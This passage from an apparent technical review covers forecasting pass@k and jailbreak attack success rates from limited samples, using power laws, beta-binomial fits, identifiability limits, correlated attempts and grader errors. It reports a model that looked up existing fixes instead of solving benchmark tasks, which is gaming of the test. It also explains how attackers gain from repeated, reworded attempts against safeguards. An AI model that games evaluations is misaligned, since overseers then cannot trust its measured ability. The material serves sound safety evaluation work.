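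The unbiased estimator doesn't exist when k is larger than n. For a single task with no successes, the forecast depends mostly on the prior. With a whole benchmark, an evaluator can estimate how p is spread across the tasks and calculate pass@1,000 from that spread. But pass@1,000 depends on tasks the model almost never solves, and 20 attempts provide little information about those tasks.

### The tasks that decide the forecast

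A task with a p of 20% is easy to forecast. It has a 99% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, and a thousand attempts are practically certain to solve it.

A run of failures does little to distinguish one low p from another. A model would usually fail all 20 attempts at a task whether p was 0.5% or 0.001%, but its chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 99% in the first case and 1% in the second.

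The forecast depends on how many of the unsolved tasks have a p roughly between 1/k and 1/n (here, 0.1% to 5%) and how many have a lower p.

### Power laws in repeated sampling

The first forecasts extended the benchmark's overall pass@k curve and ignored individual tasks. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues collected 10,000 answers from language models to each of many mathematics and programming problems. In *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, Brown (2025) reports that the share of problems with at least one correct answer often grew log-linearly with the number of attempts over four orders of magnitude, meaning that each tenfold increase added a similar number of percentage points.

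That pattern can't continue past 100%, so the researchers fitted a curve that flattens:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ A / k^γ,

where A and γ are constants for a given model and benchmark. This is a power law, and it becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Suppose pass@10 is 40% and pass@100 is 70%. The left side falls from 0.92 to 0.36, a factor of 0.39. If the next tenfold increase in attempts has the same effect, the left side falls to 0.14, and the forecast for pass@1,000 is 87%.

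Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked why the curve has this shape. When pass@k is close to 1, −ln(pass@k) nearly equals the failure rate, 1 − pass@k. For any single task the failure rate is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially because each attempt multiplies it by the same factor. They confirmed this exponential fall on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, but the failure rate averaged over the tasks fell much more slowly, as a power of k.

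This happens because the model needs more attempts to solve some tasks than others. After k attempts, it has probably solved most tasks with p well above 1/k, so the remaining failures come mainly from tasks with p of about 1/k or less. As k grows, the average failure rate therefore falls only as fast as the share of these tasks shrinks.

A Beta distribution gives an exact result. If p follows Beta(α, β) across the tasks, the average failure rate after k attempts is again B(α, β + k) / B(α, β). One more attempt multiplies this by

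(β + k) / (α + β + k) = 1 − α / (α + β + k),

which is close to 1 − α/k when k is large. The function k^(−α) shrinks by the same factor when k increases by one, since (1 + 1/k)^(−α) is also close to 1 − α/k. The failure rate therefore becomes proportional to k^(−α). The constant in front is Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

On the harder benchmark from the previous section, where p follows Beta(0.5, 9.5), this gives a failure rate of 29% at k = 100 and 15% at k = 400. Because α is 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts. With an α of 0.2, it would take 32 times as many. If p were instead 5% for every task, the same as the benchmark's average, only about one task in a billion would remain unsolved after 400 attempts.

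This result depends only on the Beta curve's shape near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that any distribution whose density near zero is proportional to p^(γ−1) produces a power law with exponent γ, and that, under mild conditions, a power law implies a density of this form. Their theory also explains why the average failure rate of repeated attacks on Meta's Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the attempts allowed, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline.

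The researchers then estimated the exponent from the spread of p. On simulated data, where they knew the true exponent, the relative error was about a tenth of the error from a straight-line fit.

### Fitting the tasks instead of the curve

Kazdan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, describe statistical problems with fitting a line to pass@k. Ordinary regression assumes the points are independent, but evaluators calculate all of them from the same attempts. For a task with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimates at all the others until they reach 100%. Regression also assumes every point is equally noisy, but in the running example the estimated standard error is 9 percentage points at k = 1 and 48 points at k = 10.

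A more basic problem is that a power law may hold only at large k. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.8/k + 0.02/k^0.1. At ten attempts it is 9.6%, of which the first term contributes 8 percentage points, so a line fitted to the first ten attempts mostly follows that term. At a thousand attempts the first term is 0.08% and the second is 1%, so a forecast from the first term alone would be too low by a factor of more than ten.

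Kazdan and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to the success counts with the beta-binomial likelihood, then calculate the forecast from the fitted distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues had sorted the observed rates into bins before fitting. When Kazdan and colleagues tried that method on tasks with evenly spread values of p, it put too much weight on values near zero, which makes forecasts of pass@k too low.

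They also changed which tasks receive the attempts. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the task with the fewest attempts. A task that the model has solved once gets no more attempts until the model has solved all the others.

Easy tasks contribute almost nothing to the uncertainty at large k, since a thousand attempts will solve a task whether its chance of success per attempt, p, is 25% or 75%. If the evaluator already knew each task's p and estimated pass@k with the plug-in method, the best number of attempts for a task would be proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)). That number is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.05% when k is 1,000. Using earlier results to choose which tasks get more attempts doesn't distort the fit, because the choice depends only on results that the likelihood already includes.

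The researchers tested the forecasts on existing data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 tasks, covering mathematics, programming and harmful requests. They made forecasts from a small part of the data and compared them with the full record. Their method was the most accurate across the models and datasets. The straight-line fit often predicted pass rates above 100%, which the researchers lowered to 100% before scoring it.

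One simulation had 64 tasks, with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only 256 attempts in total. The beta-binomial fit's typical error in forecasting pass@1,000 was 0.4 percentage points with equal numbers of attempts per task and 0.2 points with adaptive sampling. The binned method's errors were 17 and 5 points, respectively. The test favoured the beta-binomial fit because an even spread is Beta(1, 1), which has exactly the form the model assumes.

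The evidence for adaptive sampling on its own is weaker. Adaptive sampling helped most in simulations with a few very hard tasks among many easy ones, but Kazdan and colleagues found it difficult to isolate the benefit in the real data. They also acknowledge that the fitted curve's forecast may not equal the true pass@k even with unlimited attempts, because p may not follow a Beta distribution across the benchmark's tasks.

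### Forecasting ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts

Feng and colleagues apply the same idea to attack success rates in a method called SABER. They fit α and β with the beta-binomial likelihood, but their preferred forecast uses only α. For the rest, it relies on the attack success rate that they measured directly at n attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.3. The share that still fails after 1,000 attempts is 40% × 0.1^0.3, or 20%, so the forecast for ASR@1,000 is 80%. Because this forecast starts from a measured point, an error in the overall shape of the Beta curve affects it less, but the slope near zero still has to be right.

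The main test used 159 harmful requests and twelve combinations of attack method, target model and judge, with 100 attempts per request. Feng and colleagues compared the forecasts of ASR@1,000 with rates from the full number of attempts. The forecasts had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for the baseline, the plug-in estimate.

Half of the twelve combinations were easy to forecast because their true ASR@1,000 was above 97%. In the other six, the average error was 2.5 points for SABER and 17.3 for the baseline, so SABER's advantage does not come from the easy cases. SABER's largest error was about 6 points, with a forecast of 82.5% and a true figure of 88.6%. Nine of its twelve forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous in a safety test than being too high.

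The forecasts needed fairly little data. With 50 attempts per request instead of 100, the forecast error at 1,000 attempts was 2.3 points, and with 200 it was 1.3 points. Using only 40 of the 159 requests raised the error to 2.9 points.

Feng and colleagues also inverted the formula to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to succeed on 95% of the requests. In three cases, forecasts from 200 attempts gave 466, 382 and 197, while the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. When two attacks differ in α, which one looks more dangerous can change as the number of attempts grows.

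### What n attempts per task can determine

These forecasts all assume a shape for the spread of p. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that without this assumption, the success counts from n attempts per task determine only the first n moments of the spread, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. These moments are enough to calculate pass@k for k up to n, but generally not for larger k.

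The proof starts from the probability of each possible number of successes. With three attempts, a task has no successes with probability (1 − p)³, which multiplies out to 1 − 3p + 3p² − p³. The share of tasks with no successes therefore depends only on the averages of p, p² and p³ across tasks, as do the shares with one, two and three successes. The failure rate at k = 100 is the average of (1 − p)^100, which also depends on the averages of p⁴, p⁵ and every higher power up to p^100. Two benchmarks can have the same first three averages but different higher ones.

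Singh and Singh construct such pairs with a standard technique for replacing a smooth curve with a few well-chosen points. In the simplest pair, one benchmark has p spread evenly from 0 to 100%. In the other, p is 21.1% for half the tasks and 78.9% for the rest. After three attempts per task, both benchmarks have 25% of their tasks at each of 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes. The table gives the share of tasks that would remain unsolved after k attempts.

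| k | Evenly spread p | Two values of p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | about 1 in 41 billion |

The two benchmarks would give the same counts even with a million tasks each, because their four shares are identical. More tasks would only make the estimates of those shares more precise. A fourth attempt at each task would begin to distinguish the benchmarks.

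Singh and Singh give a pair of this kind for 64 attempts per task. They also show that the counts do not determine α, the exponent that the power-law forecasts depend on. Two smooth distributions of p can produce identical counts even though one has a tail exponent of 1 and the other an exponent of 2. Even with the exponent fixed at 1, the failure rate at very large k can still differ by a factor of five.

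The theorem has exceptions. Suppose n is at least 2 and, across an unlimited supply of tasks, the model succeeds on either all n attempts or none of them for each task. Then p can only be 0 or 1, and pass@k is the same for every k. The theorem also treats tasks as random draws from a population and uses only the pooled counts. On a fixed list of tasks, each task's count gives some information about its own p, though a run of failures is still consistent with a wide range of values.

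According to Milletarì and Kundu, Dewasurendra has also studied confidence intervals for pass@k and the limits on what a sample can determine about it when k exceeds the number of attempts run.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they use one survey to predict how many new species a longer survey would find. *STADS* (2018), which applies their methods to software testing, gives their rule of thumb that predictions should extend to no more than twice the original sample size. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) also assumes a power law for forecasts of the distant future.

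### How wide the range is on real benchmarks

The theorem doesn't give the size of the uncertainty, so Singh and Singh measured it with the 10,000-attempt data that Brown and colleagues released. They took four sets of results from two Llama 3 models and treated each task's observed success rate as its true p. From these rates they calculated the exact counts that an unlimited supply of such tasks would produce with 16 or 64 attempts each. They then found the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 among all distributions of p that would produce those counts.

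| Benchmark and model | Failure rate at k = 1,000 | Range from 16 attempts per task | Range from 64 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

With 16 attempts per task, the highest possible failure rate on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, is about 1.5 times the lowest. For the larger model on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, it is more than 2,600 times the lowest. Its pass@1,000 there could be anywhere from 92.4% to almost 100%. That range might be acceptable for comparing benchmark scores, but someone who relies on a thousand attempts to finish every task would learn very little from it.

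The ranges from 64 attempts are much narrower, but they hold only if the evaluator knows the exact frequency of every count. With a real benchmark of about a hundred tasks, luck adds uncertainty. Singh and Singh give a simple confidence interval that accounts for this. The failure rate at k can't be higher than the failure rate at n, and by Jensen's inequality it can't be lower than the failure rate at n raised to the power k/n. In simulations of the smaller model on MATH, with 16 attempts per task, the median 95% interval for the failure rate at k = 1,000 ran from almost zero to 42%. The interval is wider than necessary because it uses only the number of tasks with no successes.

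A forecast can also be well determined even when a task has a p between 1/k and 1/n. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one task out of 127 accounts for the whole failure rate. The model solved it 13 times in 10,000 attempts, so its p falls in that range, and solved every other task more than 20% of the time. Because this task is so far from the rest, 64 attempts per task determine the forecast almost exactly.

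In another test, Singh and Singh kept nine hard tasks fixed and changed only the success rates of 119 easy ones. With 16 attempts per task, the relative width of the range varied by a factor of 28. The relative width was greatest when the easy tasks' success rates ran from 20% to 82.5%, and smallest when they ran from 45% to 60%. A large share of failures between 1/k and 1/n is therefore a warning sign, but finding the width requires the full calculation.

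### How the beta-binomial forecast did

Singh and Singh also fitted a beta-binomial model to the exact counts for 64 attempts per task. For this comparison they gave each task's p a Jeffreys prior and updated it with the 10,000 attempts, which slightly changes the reference figures.

On GSM8K, the model forecast a failure rate of 0.001% at k = 1,000. The reference figure was 0.21%, with a 95% interval from 0.09% to 0.38%, so the forecast was too low by a factor of at least 85. A Beta curve has only two parameters, and the 126 easy tasks largely determine them, so the fitted curve gives almost no probability to success rates near zero, like that of the one hard task.

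The forecast failure rate was too high on the other three sets. On MATH it was 8.7% instead of 6.6% and 4.3% instead of 3.0%, and on CodeContests it was 72% instead of 68%. If these problems had been harmful requests, the forecasts would have understated the attack success rate.

These results are compatible with the good scores that Kazdan and colleagues report, because the two papers measure errors differently. The GSM8K forecast of pass@1,000 was 99.999% and the true figure was about 99.8%, an error of about 0.2 percentage points. This would add very little to an average of squared errors in pass@k. The ratio of failure rates matters more to someone who wants to know how many tasks will remain unsolved.

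Even 10,000 attempts leave some doubt about the reference figures. On CodeContests, the model never solved 87 of the 140 tasks. Treating those tasks as impossible gives a failure rate of 71% at k = 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior gives 68%.

### What an interval from a fitted model leaves out

SABER computes its confidence interval for ASR@N by putting each end of the interval for α into the forecasting formula. If the Beta model is correct, the result accounts for uncertainty about α. It leaves out uncertainty in the measured ASR@n and the possibility that p does not follow a Beta distribution.

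A Bayesian credible interval from a beta-binomial model also leaves out the chance that the beta distribution is the wrong shape. Suppose an evaluator runs three attempts at each of a million tasks and finds 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes on 25% of the tasks each. The fitted curve would be very close to Beta(1, 1), and the interval for the failure rate at k = 100 would be very narrow, around 1%. If p in fact takes only the two values in the earlier example, the true failure rate is about 1 in 41 billion. Adding tasks would narrow the interval but not move it closer to the true rate.

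Putting a prior on α and β doesn't solve this problem, because the analysis still considers only Beta distributions. An evaluator can add other shapes, such as one in which a share of tasks is impossible, which Verine and colleagues found informative on one benchmark. Any disagreement between the forecasts gives some idea of how much the shape matters. But when two shapes predict the same counts, the data can't distinguish between them, so their relative weights in a combined forecast come entirely from the prior.

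A forecast can still be useful if its assumptions have worked on similar tasks. SABER's twelve comparisons are evidence that the power-law form was adequate for those attacks and models when forecasting to ten times as many attempts as were run. An evaluator can run a similar check by fitting the model to the first 20 of 200 attempts per task, forecasting pass@200, and comparing the forecast with the unbiased estimate from all 200. A close match would support forecasting pass@200 from 20 attempts, but it would be weaker support for forecasting pass@2,000, which depends on tasks with a p ten times lower.

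Singh and Singh recommend reporting three results separately: direct estimates for k up to n, the range of values compatible with the counts for larger k, and forecasts that depend on a particular model, along with how well that model predicted held-out data. The range can be too wide to guide a decision, as it was for MATH with 16 attempts. The practical remedy is then to run more attempts per task. Adaptive sampling directs these attempts to the hardest tasks, but Singh and Singh caution that it cannot by itself remove the need for assumptions at large k.

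Some forecasts still cannot be checked directly. Kazdan and colleagues could not measure a p below about 1 in 10,000 with their data, and they note that AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts.

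## What if attempts are not independent, or successes are misjudged?

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that all k attempts have the same chance of success, p, and that, given p, the result of one attempt doesn't change the chances of any other. Kazdan and colleagues make this assumption for their forecasts. They note that this assumption excludes models that reflect on their own failures, programs that a model repairs after seeing error messages, and attacks that adapt as they proceed. The formula also assumes that the grader is always right.

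### How attempts become linked

Depending on what links the attempts, the formula can overstate or understate the chance of at least one success:

- An agent may carry notes or files from one attempt to the next. If they help, p rises and the formula understates the chance. If they record a wrong diagnosis, later attempts tend to repeat the mistake, and the formula overstates it.
- A user who rewrites the prompt after a failure usually moves away from what didn't work, so the formula usually understates the chance. The same applies to an attacker who rewords a refused request.
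- Attempts that share a server or a starting state tend to fail together, so the formula overstates the chance. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one possible cause. Some benchmark graders download software from outside registries that limit the number of requests, and once a team hits the limit, a whole batch of attempts can fail.
- A provider may store its answer to a prompt and return it again. Ten requests are then really one attempt, and the formula overstates the chance. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, list this kind of caching among the things that would break their statistical model.
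- A developer may update the model midway. A forecast from the earlier attempts is then too low if the update raised p and too high if it lowered p.

*InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer infrastructure, guards against hidden updates by fixing the version of every model and excluding services that can switch models without notice. But a fixed version doesn't prevent server faults. InfoQ (2025) reported that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. Some requests went to the wrong type of server, and a user's follow-up requests were then likely to go to the same server, so ten attempts by one user could all have had the same fault.

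A cruder mistake is to count the unit tests within one attempt as separate attempts. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give the example of a program that passes four of its ten tests. Putting n = 10 and c = 4 into the unbiased estimator gives a "pass@5" of 98%, even though the program failed its only attempt. In their simulated benchmark, this error produced scores of 96% to 98% for agents whose correct scores were between 0% and 13%.

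### Ten attempts in one session

A session is a group of attempts that share a server and a starting state. If p is 10% in every session, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. If a fault instead makes success impossible in half of all sessions, and p is 20% in the rest, the average success rate is still 10%.

If all ten attempts happen in one session, there is a 50% chance that none of them can succeed. If they can succeed, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The overall chance is half of that, 45%.

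| How the ten attempts are arranged | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| p is 10% in every session | 65% |
| p is 0% or 20%, with a new session for each attempt | 65% |
| p is 0% or 20%, with five attempts in each kind of session | 67% |
| p is 0% or 20%, with all ten attempts in one session | 45% |

Differences between sessions reduce the chance of at least one success only when attempts share a session. With a new session for each attempt, each one independently has a 10% chance of success. With exactly five attempts in each kind of session, the chance of at least one success is slightly above 65%, because for a given average p, failing every time is most likely when p is the same in every attempt.

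In a single session the chance cannot exceed 50%, however many attempts the user makes, while the formula gives 99.997% for a hundred. Yet the correlation between two attempts in the same session is only 0.11, which is the variance of p across sessions (0.01) divided by the variance of a single attempt (0.09). An evaluator could easily miss such a weak correlation in a few runs.

A user who knew about the fault should restart after a run of failures. After ten failures, there is a 90% probability that the session is faulty. The next attempt in that session has about a 2% chance of success, compared with 10% in a new session.

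### Do repeated runs vary too much?

If p differs between sessions, the number of successes per session varies more than a binomial distribution predicts, which is called overdispersion. If p is 50%, ten attempts should usually give between three and seven successes, so frequent counts of one and nine would suggest overdispersion.

Buran and Čadek looked for overdispersion on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. They started with a Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. They then replaced the binomial distribution with a beta-binomial that has one extra parameter, κ, for the whole benchmark. This markedly improved the fit on both. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but the standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

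Both researchers also worked on *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can rediscover 95 known security flaws in real software. Ten models examined the code for each flaw four times, with and without a background briefing. For model i and flaw j, the statistical model is

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = α + ability_i − difficulty_j,

successes_ij ~ BetaBinomial(n_ij, κp_ij, κ(1 − p_ij)).

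A small κ means repeated passes agree more often than independent draws would. Including κ raised the estimated log-probability of held-out results by 155, with a standard error of 21.

Overdispersion is weaker evidence of linked attempts than it seems. Suppose an AI model is unusually good at PHP code. It will find some PHP flaws every time, although its overall ability and the flaws' difficulty predict a p of 50%. If all four of its attempts at such a flaw succeed, they could be independent with a p near 100%, but the fitted model would treat their agreement as overdispersion. A single success count for each AI model and task cannot distinguish linked attempts from a wrongly predicted p. An evaluator could distinguish them by running several sessions for the same AI model and task and checking whether the success rate differs between sessions.

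The gaps that Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs of the same agent are about as large as independent attempts would produce. For one agent, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym software, the scores of the ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Its pass@5 and pass^5 roughly indicate how much p varies across the 500 tasks. Given that variation, independent attempts would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 or 1.4 points. With only ten runs, chance could easily explain the difference. A single run is therefore a noisy measurement, but there is little evidence here that attempts in the same run tended to succeed or fail together.

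Agreement between runs is also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. For about 80% of the pairs of model and problem, all five runs passed or all five failed. Values of p near 0 or 1 would explain this, but so would caching. The researchers sent all the requests in batches and don't know the order in which the providers processed them, so their checks could not detect gradual changes or a link that affected all runs equally.

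### What a dispersion parameter does to the posterior

An evaluator can allow for differences between sessions by giving each session its own p, drawn from Beta(κμ, κ(1 − μ)), where μ is the average success rate over all sessions. The correlation between two attempts in the same session is 1/(κ + 1), so when κ is large the attempts are nearly independent, as the ordinary model assumes.

The likelihood of c successes in one session of n attempts is the beta-binomial formula, with κμ and κ(1 − μ) in place of a and b. Suppose the ten attempts in the running example, which had one success, all took place in one session and the correlation is 0.1, so κ is 9. With a flat prior on μ, the 95% interval for the average success rate is 3% to 56%, compared with 2.3% to 41.3% when the attempts were independent.

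For ten more attempts in one new session, the interval for the chance of at least one success is 20% to 99%, almost the same as before, because the test was also ten attempts in one session. The interval changes more when k is much larger than the number of attempts in the test. For a hundred attempts in one new session, it starts at 51% instead of 90%.

Extra attempts in the same session soon add little information. If attempts in a session have correlation ρ, n of them tell us about as much about μ as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent attempts. With ρ = 0.1, ten attempts count as 5.3, and a thousand count as 9.9. An evaluator who wants to know μ therefore needs more sessions. Estimating κ also takes several sessions, with at least two attempts in each.

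### When the grader passes a failure

Suppose a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent. If a model that cannot do the task makes 100 attempts, the chance that the grader rejects them all is 0.99^100, or 37%. The chance that it passes at least one is therefore 63%.

Let ε be the share of failures that the grader passes. The share of passes that are genuine is then

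p / (p + (1 − p)ε).

If 1% of failed attempts are wrongly judged as passes (ε = 1%), the chance that a pass is genuine is 92% for a task with a p of 10%, but only 9% for a task with a p of 0.1%. More attempts make a pass more likely, but they don't make a given pass more likely to be genuine. Tasks that need many attempts usually have a low p, so false passes matter most at large k.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts recheck mathematics answers that an automatic grader had passed. The experts rejected 28% of the answers when two attempts were enough to get a pass, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Language models rejected far fewer when they did the rechecking.

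In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied the same problem in programming. Models wrote programs until one passed HumanEval's original tests, and the researchers then used a larger set of tests to check whether that program was correct. Weaker models produced more false passes, mostly on tasks with poor tests. Some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their programs that passed the original tests were wrong. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even assuming computing was free. When the penalty was larger than the reward for a correct program, the best number for some models was zero.

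### Putting grading errors into the model

Graders also reject some correct answers. If δ is the share of successes that a grader rejects, then

observed pass rate = p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)ε.

The evaluator replaces p with this rate in the binomial likelihood, then multiplies by the prior for p as usual. When δ and ε are known, this is easy to compute on a grid of values of p.

Suppose a model gets one pass in 100 attempts. If the grader is perfect, p cannot be zero. But if ε is 1% and δ is 0, a model that always fails would get one pass on average, and under a flat prior the posterior density is highest at p = 0. An evaluator who initially gave p = 0 a probability of 50%, and spread the rest evenly between 0 and 1, would now give p = 0 a probability of 98%.

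In practice the evaluator has to estimate ε, and small errors in it matter at large k. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) measured ε for two automatic graders that judge whether an image matches a prompt, by pairing images with the wrong prompts so that every pass was an error. One grader passed 1 of 3,200 pairs and the other passed none of 2,108. The 95% upper limit on ε for the second grader is still 0.14%. At that rate, a prompt that the image generator never gets right would have a 30% chance of at least one pass in 256 images. The graders may also make more errors on near misses, since unrelated images are easy to reject.

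Wang and colleagues also recalculated their results with a rule that counted a prompt as solved only if at least two images passed. Their main finding held: fast image generators usually did better with one image per prompt, and the slower models they were trained to imitate did better with many. If each failed attempt independently has a probability ε of 1% of being judged a success, this rule would cut the chance of wrongly counting a prompt as solved after 100 failed attempts from 63% to 26%. It would also discard some genuine successes on the hardest tasks.

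The rule is much less useful if grading errors cluster by task. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 sets of eight answers, each set from one model answering one mathematics question. Grading errors within a set had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers gave about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. Answers to the same question often share a format that the grader handles badly. Xin notes that differences in difficulty between questions may explain part of the correlation.

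If false passes had that correlation and still averaged 1%, about 5% of sets of 100 failures would contain at least one false pass, but those sets would average about 21. Requiring two passes would only reduce the 5% to 4%. If a task's tests accept a common wrong answer, the remedy is to fix the tests or check the passes by hand.

Ignoring this correlation also makes estimates of ε look far too certain. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compares two Bayesian models that estimate graders' error rates from repeated judgments. The binomial model's intervals for the false-pass rate missed the value calculated from human labels in all 42 settings. The beta-binomial model's intervals contained it in 31, though on the easier of the two benchmarks they were about twelve times as wide as the binomial model's.

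### Broken tasks and shortcuts

If a task's tests reject every correct answer, δ is 100% and no number of attempts will produce a pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark, are broken. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that after its maintainers changed 28 tasks, every task on the benchmark had at least one success. The largest gains were on tasks where outdated software, unsuitable computing resources or faulty instructions had caused the failures. A faulty test can therefore produce a record of no successes, and anyone using a prior that puts a lump of probability at p = 0 would mistake this for a limit of the model.

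A grader can also be right that an attempt succeeded but credit the wrong skill. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. After Cursor blocked access to the project's history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The second figure is the one to use for predicting how often the model can fix a new bug.

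### Could a user find the one success?

Pass@k overstates what users get when they have no proof checker or thorough set of tests to find the correct output. It did so when Chen and colleagues picked Codex's programs by their average log-probability.

Taking the most common answer works only if the correct answer is more common than any wrong one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) shows that on many mathematics problems, only a small fraction of 10,000 samples was correct. If 30 samples give the right answer and 500 give the same wrong one, a vote picks the wrong one, and drawing more samples makes that error more likely. Stroebl and colleagues also cite evidence that scoring the outputs with a second model stops helping as the number of outputs grows.

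People can sometimes sort the successes from the failures themselves. In HoF-Bench, four passes produced three or four distinct reports for every known flaw the model rediscovered, which is few enough to review. Nobody checked the other reports, so some of them may also describe real flaws. For harmful requests, whether people can find the successes depends on the type of harm. An attacker can run a piece of attack code to see whether it works, but someone with a hundred different recipes for a dangerous substance may have no safe way to tell which one is right.

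### Weak set-ups and unrealistic tasks

A posterior for p applies only to the prompt, tools and tasks in the test. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 in two agent programs on the same 500 software issues. On average, the model solved 63.5% of the issues per attempt in one program and 34.9% in the other. With ten runs of each, both averages are precise to within about a percentage point, but an evaluator who had tried only the second program could not have told from those runs that the model would do much better in the first.

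A small change to the prompt may matter. Jiang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same ten tasks under two system prompts that differed only in the agent's name, and pass@5 was 98.8% under one and 79.3% under the other. The gap amounts to about two of the ten tasks, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of a name.

Combining models can also find successes that one model would miss. In HoF-Bench, four passes by the best single model found 65 flaws, while one pass by each of the four leading models found 68 on average. In a safety test, a weak set-up makes the model look less dangerous than it is. After n failures, the upper bound of 3/n on p applies only to that set-up, and an attacker with better tools may have a much higher p.

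The tasks may also differ from real use. HoF-Bench specifies which files the model should examine, including the one with the flaw, while a real attacker or defender would have to search the whole project. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) lists other concerns about programming benchmarks, such as task descriptions that differ from developers' actual requests.

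## Do Bayesian intervals and rankings hold up when tested?

Even when attempts are independent and the grader makes no errors, a 95% interval may contain the true p in more or fewer than 95% of cases. Researchers check this with simulations, where they can set the true p and measure the share of intervals that contain it, called the coverage.

### Coverage in simulations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova measured coverage in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 values of p from a flat distribution and simulated 200 tests for each value at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 graded results). Each test is mathematically the same as a series of attempts at one task.

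The usual interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on a normal approximation. With 100 results, these 95% intervals contained the true p only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also contained it too rarely. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval was too wide. Bayesian intervals with a flat prior and Wilson intervals both did well at every sample size. The Wilson interval contains every p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p, where n is the number of results.

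The main simulation gave the Bayesian intervals an advantage, because it drew the true values of p from the same flat distribution used as the prior. When the prior matches the distribution of true values, a 95% credible interval has an average coverage of exactly 95%, whatever the number of results.

The paper's further tests are therefore more informative. When the researchers drew p from narrower distributions but kept the flat prior, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, though this problem faded fairly quickly as the data grew. They also fixed p at 50%, 80% and 95% and found much the same pattern. By symmetry, 95% is equivalent to 5%, so none of the fixed values was as extreme as p would be for a task that a model almost never solves.

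The binomial distribution gives the coverage for such tasks. The table shows how often a 95% interval from ten attempts contains the true p.

| True p | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian, flat prior | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 65% | 93% | 93% | 98.7% |
| 50% | 89% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The normal approximation does badly at low p because its interval has zero width after ten failures. The equal-tailed Bayesian interval starts at 0.23% after ten failures, so it can never contain a p of 0.1%. If the evaluator switches to a one-sided upper bound whenever there are no successes, coverage at that p rises to 99%.

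*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also compares intervals that use no prior. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95% but fell as low as 89%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage was almost always above 95%.

Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage when Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Each group had its own success rate, as each task does in a hierarchical model. Only the Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every test size, and its coverage stayed close to 95% even when the prior for the overall success rate was wrong. The normal approximation's coverage was too low on small tests, even with a standard correction for grouping.

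### The same coverage for pass@k

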